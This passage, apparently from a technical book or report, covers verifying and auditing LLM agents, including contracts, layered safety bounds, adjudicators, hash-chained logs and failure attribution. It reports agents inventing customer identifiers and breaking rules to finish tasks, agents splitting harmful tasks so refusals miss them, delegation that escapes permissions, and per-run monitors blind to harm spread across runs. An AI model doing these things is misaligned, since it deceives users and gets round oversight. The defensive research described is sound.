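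The last two steps of the calendar agent could have these contracts:

| Step | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Update the event | The user has approved a new time, and the time has a time zone | The calendar shows the meeting at the approved time |
| 5. Write and send the notice | The calendar shows the meeting at the approved time | Every attendee receives that time |

Step 4 guarantees what step 5 assumes. If the user has approved a time and both steps satisfy their contracts, every attendee receives the approved time.

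The chain proves only what the combined guarantees cover. Neither contract mentions private details, so the agent could satisfy both and still name the clinic. The builder can add to step 5 the guarantee that the message contains nothing private from its recipient. Step 5 can meet this guarantee only if it receives information about which details are private from whom, so its contract must include that as a new assumption, and an earlier step must guarantee it. If step 1 returns only event titles, anyone who reads the contracts can see that the assumption is not met, which the original list of five checks did not show.

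An assumption must also stay true until the next step relies on it. If the user moves the meeting again just after step 4 finishes, step 5 may announce the old time even though step 4 met its contract.

### A care robot with three layers

A language model keeps its promises only some of the time, so its contracts need probabilities. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, divide an agent's safety among three layers, each with a contract that holds at some rate. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a home for elderly people to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m. The robot should check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through the layers in order:

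- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours or to cross a bathroom with the cameras on. It guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms and breaks no policy.
- The operational layer assumes such a plan and uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the layer permits the trip but sets a speed limit.
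- The functional layer assumes permitted conditions and controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm when the robot hands something over.

The functional layer also reports obstacles upward, so the system can make a new plan when rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18.

Suppose the three layers keep their contracts in 99%, 98% and 97% of runs. A run is safe only if all three do. The share of safe runs then depends on how the failures overlap:

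| How the failures fall | Unsafe runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 1% + 2% + 3% = 6% | 94% |
| Independently | 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 5.9% | 94.1% |
| In the same runs as far as possible | 3% | 97% |

An assessor who knows only the three rates can therefore guarantee a combined rate of at least 94%, however the layers depend on each other. The combined rate can be at most 97%, the rate of the weakest layer.

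Bensalem and colleagues use lower rates of 95%, 90% and 92% in their illustration, which give a floor of 77%, or 78.7% under independence. They based the rates loosely on published results for similar components, so the numbers don't describe an actual robot.

Their preferred formula is exact and needs no assumption about independence:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given that the user layer held) × P(functional layer holds, given that both held)

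To use this formula, a builder should measure the rate for step 5 of the calendar agent on inputs that steps 1 to 4 produced in runs where they worked. Tidy inputs written by hand for the test could give a different rate, and multiplying by it would then give the wrong result.

### Why shared failures help a chain

Failures that coincide are dangerous when a check is supposed to catch a step's mistakes. In a chain they do the opposite. The difference is easiest to see with two parts that fail in 1% and 5% of runs:

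| Arrangement | Harm if failures never coincide | Harm if independent | Harm if they coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps that must both be right | 6% | 5.95% | 5% |
| A step and a check, where harm needs both to fail | 0% | 0.05% | 1% |

In the chain, one failure makes the whole run fail, so a second failure in the same run does no further damage. Concentrating the same number of failures in fewer runs leaves more runs with none.

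Wrongly assuming independence barely matters for this chain, but it could understate the harm that gets past the check by a factor of 20. An assessor can therefore add up the failure rates along a short chain and measure dependence only for the checks.

Adding up the steps' failure probabilities gives a less useful bound as a chain grows. For 100 steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds at least 90% of the time, close to the 90.5% expected if failures are independent. For 1,000 such steps, the lower bound is zero, while independence would give 37%. The builder of a long task then needs to know how failures cluster, or needs much more reliable steps.

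Bensalem and colleagues also show how a chain of layers might be safe more often than if the layers were independent. They suppose that the operational layer succeeds 90% of the time overall but 94% of the time when the user layer has succeeded, and that the functional layer succeeds 96% of the time when both have. The whole chain is then safe in 85.7% of runs. They attribute the gain to the user layer, which removes plans that would have caused problems later.

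But if 90% is the operational layer's rate over all runs, a rate of 94% after a good plan implies a rate of only 14% after a bad one. The improvement in the formula then comes from the same clustering of failures. Better plans would make the robot safer beyond that only if they raised the layer's overall rate above 90%.

To account for shared failures, they offer a formula that adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the simple floor. The result is an upper bound, not a lower bound as they claim, because it counts runs as safe even when all three layers fail. In their example, the formula gives 83.0%, while the full calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%.

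They also warn that more joint failure raises the risk to the whole system. This holds if a shared language model makes every layer fail more often, or if one layer is meant to catch another's mistakes. But when the layers form a chain, so that any one failure makes the system fail, more joint failure lowers the risk if each layer's failure rate stays the same. They imply as much when they say that ignoring positive correlation makes an estimate pessimistic. A builder therefore has to check, for each hazard, whether the layers form a chain or back each other up. For example, the functional layer can stop a collision that a careless plan would have caused, but it can't detect that a resident wanted to be left alone.

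### From the bounds to a working agent

The formulas need rates that are hard to estimate, because standard statistical bounds require independent samples and each step of a run depends on what came before. Bensalem and colleagues add that the same instruction can produce different plans. That variation alone doesn't prevent estimating a rate, just as we can estimate how often a coin lands heads even though individual tosses differ.

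An assessor can avoid part of the problem by counting whole runs instead of steps, if the runs use separate tasks and the agent carries no memory between them. For other cases, Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but say that nobody has extended them to the layers of an agent. Any error in a layer's rate also affects the total. In their example, overestimating the operational layer's rate by four points inflates the total by about 3.6 points.

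As with checks, a new model makes the old rates out of date, although the contracts can stay the same. Conditions can also drift, and under an ordinary contract even a slight breach of an assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a slight breach to weaken the guarantee only slightly.

This works where someone can measure the size of the breach. For example, a robot that moves slightly too fast needs slightly more room to stop. Language has no comparable measure. "Tell Bob why" and "don't tell Bob why" are almost the same text but have opposite meanings. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their idea currently works only in domains with a suitable measure of distance.

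When several agents work together, the user layer checks that one person has authorised the request, but it doesn't check what other agents say. An agent could therefore pick up a false belief from the others even if no single message is openly malicious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a verified person, but they leave its design to future work.

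### Whether three layers are the minimum

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages, because the relevant information arrives at three different times. The instruction and the policies are available before the robot senses the room. The state of the room becomes known only through the sensors, and the robot's path exists only once it moves. They say a design with fewer stages must either leave something uncertified or rebuild the three stages inside a single component.

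The core of the argument is sound. No check can use information that does not exist yet, so approving a plan in advance cannot replace looking into Room 15. But the argument arrives at three layers because its starting requirements call for one check before observation, one that depends on sensing and one that depends on movement. A simpler design that works would not count as a counterexample, because it would be classified as three layers with hidden boundaries. The claim that hidden boundaries make a system harder to audit is more convincing.

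The calendar agent fits the scheme badly. The functional layer has little to do, because the agent has no motors to control and nothing is left to adjust once the mail server accepts a message. The user layer has a more serious problem. Bensalem and colleagues want it to settle questions of meaning and permission before the agent observes anything. But a check that finishes before step 1 cannot decide whether a notice is proper, because that depends on what the agent finds in the calendar and who will receive the message.

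The experimental support is weak too. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and agents did worse in their actions than in the content they wrote. They describe these results as consistent with their argument, not as proof. The results show that the agents needed better safeguards, but provide little evidence about how many layers those safeguards should have.

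These objections do not defeat a weaker rule, which requires a check before each irreversible action, after all the relevant information has arrived. For the calendar agent, this check runs directly before `send_email`. The right number of stages then depends on how many irreversible actions the task contains and when the information for them becomes available.

### A limit that two agents break together

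A well-placed check can still fail if it covers too little of the system. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each agent sees only its own part of the system, and each purchase follows the agent's rules and fits the budget on its own. But if both agents buy at the same time, they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

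Contracts would reveal the problem if the agents acted in a fixed order. After the purchase of $45,000, the first agent could guarantee only that $55,000 remained, but the second would need to assume $60,000, so checking the guarantee against the assumption would expose the mismatch. When the agents act in parallel, there is no such link to check.

Sterling's remedy is to enforce an invariant, a condition on the whole system that must hold after every step. Here the invariant is that total spending never exceeds $100,000. The agents can only send spending proposals to an adjudicator, which is ordinary code that has access to the whole system's state. Suppose the $45,000 proposal arrives first. The adjudicator accepts it because the total would be $45,000, then rejects the second proposal because it would bring the total to $105,000. It records each decision in a log that nobody can edit,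 and for each rejection it also records the invariant that the proposal would have broken.

The system starts within the limit, and the adjudicator accepts only changes that keep it there, so it always stays within the limit. This holds whatever the agents propose, even if they are confused or an attacker controls them, so the builder doesn't need to know either agent's catch rate.

The same method could prevent the Mill Street disclosure. The adjudicator would keep a list of what the agent has told each office about each private event, and the invariant would be that no office learns both the place and the reason. After Bob's notice mentions Mill Street, the adjudicator would reject a notice that tells Carol about a medical appointment. To do this, it must check the second email before it goes out and have a record that Bob and Carol share an office.

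Sterling states that the guarantee has limits. The adjudicator enforces invariants as written, even bad ones, so a budget rule that covers purchases but omits subscriptions will let subscriptions through. People with authority over the system may also approve changes that break an invariant. Finally, the guarantee covers safety (nothing forbidden happens) but not liveness (something useful eventually happens), so an adjudicator that rejected every proposal would protect the budget but accomplish nothing.

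The wide view also creates a privacy risk, because the calendar adjudicator would have to hold the private facts it protects. Sterling does not address the confidentiality of the log. An adjudicator written in ordinary code at least avoids the risk that an LLM would disclose a clinic's name because it judged the name to be a helpful explanation.

Attackers can deliberately exploit the same gap between parts and whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents which usually refuse a harmful task when it is stated whole refuse far less often when it is split into harmless-looking parts. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that judges each run in isolation, however capable, cannot distinguish a harmful sequence of runs from a harmless one if the two look alike run by run. An invariant helps against either problem only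 if the state it covers spans all the parts.

### Whether blocking bad actions makes the task safe

Enforcing a rule prevents the forbidden action, but the user also wants the task done. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues concluded that blocking unsafe actions at runtime does not reliably lead to agents completing tasks safely.

That answer rests mainly on one experiment. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the most heavily guarded design, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier, which had the company's rules and could reject a tool call and ask for another. A task counted as a success if the final database was correct, and as a safe success if the agent had also broken no rule along the way.

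| Model and setting | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the shop, verifiers intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, yet almost none of its tasks ended in safe success. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that this finding is evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion.

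One reason for the gap is that interception is measured per proposal, while a single violation makes a whole run unsafe. The kind of violation also matters. GPT-OSS-20B used details it had made up, such as customer names or order numbers, in 93.7% of its runs in the shop. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The agent then completed the task without establishing who the customer was.

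A verifier that judges a call by its wording has trouble recognising an invented identifier, because it looks like a real one. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This rule is easy to apply, but only if the checker has access to the run's history.

Blocking sometimes worked as intended. In one airline task, the verifier rejected a change to a booking because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent apologised, asked for the details and finished the task safely. More often, a blocked agent failed to find a permitted way to finish the task. The designs with verifiers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct design.

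Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refusal puts the agent in a situation its training rarely covered, which makes further mistakes more likely. They present this as a hypothesis that no study in their survey tests. The hypothesis fits the better results of Agent-C, which avoids refusals altogether.

The evidence is too narrow to estimate a general rate. Both models are far behind current ones, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low. They cite another benchmark, which did not test blocking, where the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint. A builder can still conclude from these results that the share of bad actions a check blocks is a poor substitute for the share of tasks that end both correctly and safely.

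### Rules for the whole task

Some requirements concern the order of events or their eventual result, so they don't belong in the contract of a single step. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, where 13 of the 38 studies use it.

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, provide a starting list. They define 16 properties for an agent that divides a user's request among other agents and tools, and 14 for the life of each sub-task. In their example, a user asks a financial planner to create a budget and invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment. A safety property says that no investment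 may happen before the risk calculation has finished. A liveness property says that every request eventually gets a response:

always (request → eventually response)

Another property forbids a final response until every planned sub-task has started. This would catch an agent that skips a step of its own plan, but not a plan that lacked the step from the beginning.

Allegrini and colleagues also describe harm that arises only from delegation. One agent has no access to a sensitive tool, so it gives an innocent-sounding task to another agent that has access. Neither agent exceeds its own permissions, but together they give the first agent something it should not have. A rule has to cover the whole chain of requests to prevent this.

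For the calendar agent, two useful rules are:

- always (meeting moved → eventually every attendee notified)
- never (an office knows both the place and the reason)

Software can enforce the "never" rule by blocking the call that would break it. The "eventually" rule is harder to enforce, because an agent that has not yet written to Bob may still do so. Dantas and colleagues interpret such rules for finite runs, where "eventually" means before the run ends. Bob needs the news before noon, and the run may end after that, so the builder should add a deadline.

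Proving such properties in advance is even harder for several agents than for one, because their states multiply. Ten agents with ten possible states each have 10 billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues add that if agents can't see each other's internal state, as is normal for language models, some questions about what a group of them could bring about are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case. The exhaustive Alloy search on the calendar agent was manageable because it covered few tools and a bounded number of steps.

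Contracts between segments of a plan might make longer tasks manageable by letting engineers prove one segment at a time. Dantas and colleagues list such contracts as a research direction, so builders cannot yet treat them as an established method for agents.

### End-to-end tests and what remains for the steps

A builder can write rules only for harms that someone has anticipated. An end-to-end test runs the whole task and examines the outcome, so it can also expose harmful combinations of steps that no rule covers. But the tester has to check the right outcome. Sah and colleagues' benchmark compared the final database with the correct one. More than a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's runs succeeded by that measure, but nearly all of those had broken a rule.

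The tester of the calendar agent should therefore check the final calendar, collect every message, and work out what each group of recipients could learn from all the messages they received.

End-to-end tests also need fewer runs to estimate how often the whole task fails. After about 100 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the task fails less than 3% of the time. To reach the same figure by testing three steps separately, the tester would have to show that each step fails less than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 tests per step without a failure. Each of those three results also has a 5% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so confidence in the total is only 85%.

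Separate steps are still useful, partly because some faults are too rare to study with end-to-end tests. If step 1 reads the wrong time zone in one run out of 1,000, about six of 6,000 complete runs will contain the fault. A tester who can feed wrong hours directly into step 2 can study thousands of such cases. Rules that cover the whole task also depend on the steps. An adjudicator can enforce a spending limit only if the agent stops before each purchase and states the amount, and a monitor can enforce a "never" rule only at a point where it can still refuse the action.

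Decomposition can also replace a requirement that does not add up with a stricter one that does. The Mill Street notices showed that two notices can each meet the requirement "This notice does not disclose the diagnosis" and still disclose it together. If each notice instead meets the requirement "This notice contains nothing from the private event," the two together contain nothing from the event either. Keeping the event out of the writing step enforces this requirement, and the builder doesn't have to foresee that Bob and Carol share an office.

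## Auditing an agent from its step records

A builder can redesign the calendar agent so that the appointment never reaches the writing step, but an outside auditor must verify that the builder did this and that it worked. The auditor's main evidence is the step records, which help them reconstruct individual runs, estimate how often runs go wrong, look for the step at fault and decide whether the safety argument still holds.

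### What a record must contain

Rousek (2026), in *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support*, describes auditability as an authorised reviewer's ability to reconstruct a run under set rules on retention, sources and access. The paper is conceptual and tests no system, but its main warning is hard to dispute. Nobody can reliably rebuild later what the system did not capture at the time, so the builder has to decide in advance what an auditor will need. For the calendar agent's fifth step, that would be roughly this:

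| Field | What it holds for step 5 | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full prompt as the model received it, with the source of each part | What the model could have used |
| Output | Everything the model wrote, including drafts | What the model proposed |
| Tool call | The `send_email` call with its recipients, text and time, and the server's reply | What left the system, and when |
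| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its settings and the builder's instructions | Which version of the agent produced the record |
| Authority | The wording of the user's approval, and how often the agent has used it | Whether anyone permitted the action |
| Check result | The check's version, its input and its verdict | Whether the check ran, and on what |

Ordinary logs often lack the authority field. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule checker. The checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The number of times an approval is used also matters, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can act on the same approval several times.

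The input field has to hold the prompt "as the model received it" because many harnesses condense a long context before the next call. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, condensing preserved only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If the harness dropped a user's instruction such as "don't tell colleagues why", an auditor who saw only the original conversation would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

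Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much these fields help. Their software records each movement of information between the prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They used 240 controlled runs, half with a planted fault. Tracing backward through the full records found the faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for a standard tracing format. Removing the fields that link each output to its inputs lowered the rate for the full records to 48.3%. Because the researchers planted the types of fault that their records were designed to expose, the result shows that records can contain enough information to find a fault, but not how often an auditor would find one that occurred naturally.

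### Protecting records from later change

After a leak, a builder may be tempted to tidy the records, and an agent with access to its own log could overwrite it by accident. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify. They also chain the records together with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

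*h*ₙ = hash(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone removes the clinic's name from record 5, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored with record 6. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash as well.

A builder who controls the whole store can do that. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from their design, but in an outside audit the builder is the one being examined. A simple remedy is for the builder to send the auditor the latest hash every evening. If the builder later changed an earlier record, the recomputed hash would not match the one the auditor already holds.

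The chain cannot show that a record was true or complete when the harness wrote it. If the agent sent mail without going through the harness, the chain would have no gap. An auditor can look for such messages by comparing the step records with a log the harness does not write, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

### Why a rerun may come out differently

A record shows what happened in one run. An auditor may also want to rerun the agent to see how often the same thing happens or whether a repair works, but the rerun can differ from the original for several reasons.

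Rerunning an agent may not reproduce the recorded run. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and *ReCast* notes that the same system can produce substantially different traces on the same task. The provider may also have changed or retired the model. The calendar will have changed too, and a live rerun would send Bob another email. An auditor can avoid the calendar and email problems by feeding the stored tool results back to the model instead of calling the tools. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* uses a similar method, exactly replaying the start of a successful run before injecting an error.

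Some causes of an agent's behavior may not appear in the stored prompt. A model's server often keeps a KV cache, which stores partial calculations from text already processed so the server doesn't have to repeat them. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers cancelled part of a run and removed its text from the next request, but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed the problem every time. The record should therefore identify the server session or note that the provider hides it.

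Failing to reproduce a leak is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. If the stored input leads to a leak in 20% of reruns, there is about an 11% chance that none of ten reruns will leak. The stored email shows what the agent sent, regardless of the rerun results.

### An audit of the calendar leak

Suppose that Bob mentions the clinic three months later and the user complains. The auditor recomputes the hashes for that week, compares the last one with the copy received at the time, and reads the run's five records:

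1. `list_events` returned the private appointment, with the user as its only attendee.
2. The model identified the appointment and Bob's meeting as the clash.
3. The model proposed 3 p.m., and the user approved the sentence "Move the meeting with Bob to 3 p.m."
4. `update_event` moved that meeting and nothing else.
5. The prompt contained the whole calendar result. The email gave Bob the new time and named the clinic. The check compared the recipients and the time, and passed.

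The auditor then searches backward for the clinic's name. It appears in record 1 and in the prompt for step 5, but the user never typed it, so the calendar is the likely source. Rerunning step 5 with the calendar text replaced by neutral text could confirm this. The model's stated reason for the notice can't, because it may not reflect what actually produced the notice. The auditor also confirms from the records that the user approved only the new time and that the check did not cover private details.

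It is less clear which step was at fault. The model chose to include the clinic at step 5, but the builder had given that step the whole calendar when it needed only a time and some names. If the auditor reports only the model's choice, the builder may just add a better screener. The auditor should therefore report the design decision too.

The auditor checks each premise of the safety argument. The Record premise holds for this run, since the auditor could reconstruct it. The Coverage premise fails because the builder never traced disclosure to the contents of the email, so the argument fails too. The leak also disproves any claim that the agent never discloses private details, but not a claim that it does so in fewer than one run in 1,000, which the auditor can test only with a sample of runs.

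### How many runs to sample

If a fraction *p* of runs fail and the auditor samples *n* of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%. For small *p*, that gives:

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

No failures in 300 runs therefore supports a rate below about 1%, and a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. Finding even one failure weakens the result:

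| Failures found | Upper bound from 300 runs | Upper bound from 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

These bounds assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer notices only 80% of leaks, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of 1.25%, not 1%. The run the user complained about does not belong in the table, because the auditor did not find it by random sampling. Wang and colleagues, in their study of long-running agents, note that combining known failures with representative runs requires weights. They also want evaluators to count every attempted task, including those that timed out or that the agent handed to a person. Otherwise a builder could lower the reported failure rate by leaving out runs that ended badly.

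Counting steps as if they were runs is another way to get a bound that is too low. Suppose an auditor examines 30 runs of 50 steps each and finds no bad steps. Treating the 1,500 steps as independent gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the share of bad steps. But the steps in a run share a prompt, a calendar and often a mistake, such as the wrong time zone. The correction for a panel of judges with correlated errors also works here. For *m* steps per run with correlation *ρ* between them, it becomes:

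effective sample = total steps / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 steps provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5%. If the steps in a run always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a sample without failures, so counting whole runs is safer. Wang and colleagues, like Huang, go further and group all attempts at the same task. For the calendar agent, 300 runs caused by one user's weekly appointment would provide little information about other users.

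Step records can also make sampling more efficient. Suppose only 5% of runs involve a private event. A random sample of 300 runs will contain about 15 with private events, and if none of them leaks, the auditor can only conclude that the leak rate for such runs is below 18%. If the auditor instead uses the step 1 records to find runs with private events, samples 300 of them, and finds no leaks, that bound drops to 1%. If no other run can leak, the bound for all runs is 0.05%. However, the builder's labels determine which runs count as private, so the auditor should also sample some of the other runs.

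The auditor, not the builder, should choose the runs. METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Similarly, a builder who picks 300 clean runs for an auditor can make the agent look better than the full records would support.

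### Software that looks for the step at fault

An auditor can easily read five records, but needs a way to narrow the search in a run with hundreds of steps. Much of the research on this uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, and a hand-built system called Magentic-One produced the other 58. Experts agreed on the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

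The first methods gave a language model the whole log at once, gave it the log one step at a time, or had it repeatedly halve the section of the log it was searching. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the three identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

Newer methods trace how information moved through the run. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start from the wrong final answer and work backward through the steps that fed into it. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model predicts, without rerunning the agents, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

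*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which earlier results each step used. In one run, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had left it out of the comparison, so the system identified step 16 as the error, as the experts had. Across the Who&When benchmark, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of runs and came within three steps in 71.7%.

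Other systems learn from labelled examples. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small classifier to rank the steps of a run by the words and fragments of words they contain. Researchers have tested three of the four methods below on errors they planted themselves as well as on natural failures, and all three score much higher on the planted errors:

| Method | Exact step found, natural failures | Exact step found, planted errors |
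|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% and 50.0% (the two parts of Who&When) | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% (Who&When) | 80.3% |
| *ReCast* | 33.3% and 45.4% (Who&When); 27.0% and 35.7% (TraceElephant) | 91.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27.1% (TraceElephant); 37.5% (part of Who&When) | 90.9% |

The planted errors all come from *Who&When Pro*. Scores on it can mislead, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains. In the *Who&When Pro* runs from one text-game agent, the written reasoning stops right after the planted error, so a rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time without using the text's content. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. In a second agent system, where the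 reasoning continues to the end, a classifier that saw one step at a time still found 95.2% of the errors. It could not compare a step with earlier ones, so it must have recognised something in the wording.

On another benchmark, which mixes both types of failure, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, now an old model, found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. An auditor investigates natural failures, so the middle column of the table is the relevant one.

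A trained locator may also fail on an unfamiliar agent. When Duan and colleagues tested theirs on agent systems excluded from its training, it found 49.0% of the planted errors overall, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last step.

Software is better at recognising what went wrong in a run than at finding the step where it happened. In *VERSE* (2026), a model examined 1,354 runs with one planted fault each. Its first choice for the kind of fault was right 62.0% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Omissions were especially hard to locate. In all 169 runs where the fault was stopping too early, the model named the message just after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its best automated judge was fairly good at detecting whether an agent had relied on a planted fault (an F1 score of 0.82), but found the first step that relied on the fault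 in only 45 of 88 runs.

Sometimes a run fails without any faulty step by the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs by tool-using agents and set aside 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must always name a faulty step would wrongly attribute those failures to the agent.

These methods also start from a run already known to have failed. The calendar agent completed its task, so nobody would have had a reason to use a locator on the run until the user complained. For now, a locator seems most useful for suggesting where a person should start reading. The top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' system included the faulty step in 77.8% of natural failures on one test, but those runs averaged only about nine steps, and an ordinary keyword search reached 65.9%.

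An auditor reviewing many failures can also look for a pattern without finding the exact step where each one occurred. *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (hamel.dev, 2025) suggests a table that counts failures by the last stage that succeeded and the first that failed. If most of the calendar agent's failures fell between updating the event and sending the notice, the auditor would know where to look even if some individual diagnoses were wrong.

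### What the law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

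The Act as adopted in 2024 started these duties on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Builders should check the date in the current consolidated text, since it determines whether the duties already apply to them.

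A calendar agent that only moves meetings would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly states what logs are for and lets the provider choose which fields to record. It does not explicitly require the full prompt or the wording of an approval, so a log could arguably comply and still contain too little detail to explain the leak. The voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, is similarly general. Organisations that follow it must decide when to keep event logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use.

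### Storage, reviewers' time and privacy

For an agent that works with text, storage is the smallest burden of keeping step records. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes because they hold hashes and labels and point to the full text elsewhere. Writing one typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. At ten records per run, a firm that sends 1,000 notices a week would add about 5 megabytes of records a week, plus the stored calendars and emails. Agents that work from screenshots can need gigabytes for every thousand records.

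Reviewers' time is harder to reduce. At five minutes per run, a sample of 300 takes 25 hours and a sample of 3,000 takes 250. A model can read the records faster, but its error rates affect the result, so Wang and colleagues recommend that people recheck some of its verdicts. The recheck should include runs the model passed, because a missed leak makes the measured failure rate too low.

Keeping complete records puts the user's privacy at risk. The record that lets an auditor trace the clinic's name is also another copy of the user's medical information, which reviewers can read and attackers can steal. EU data protection law gives health data special protection and bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest encrypting the full text or restricting access to it, and using keyed hashes for identifiers. If a short event title is stored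 as an ordinary hash, someone could recover it by hashing likely titles until one matches. With a keyed hash, they would also need the secret key.

A builder could apply the same idea to whole messages, deleting the text after a set period but keeping its keyed hash in the chain. The auditor could no longer search old emails for leaks. But if Bob still had his copy, the auditor could use the key to confirm that it exactly matched the message the agent had sent.
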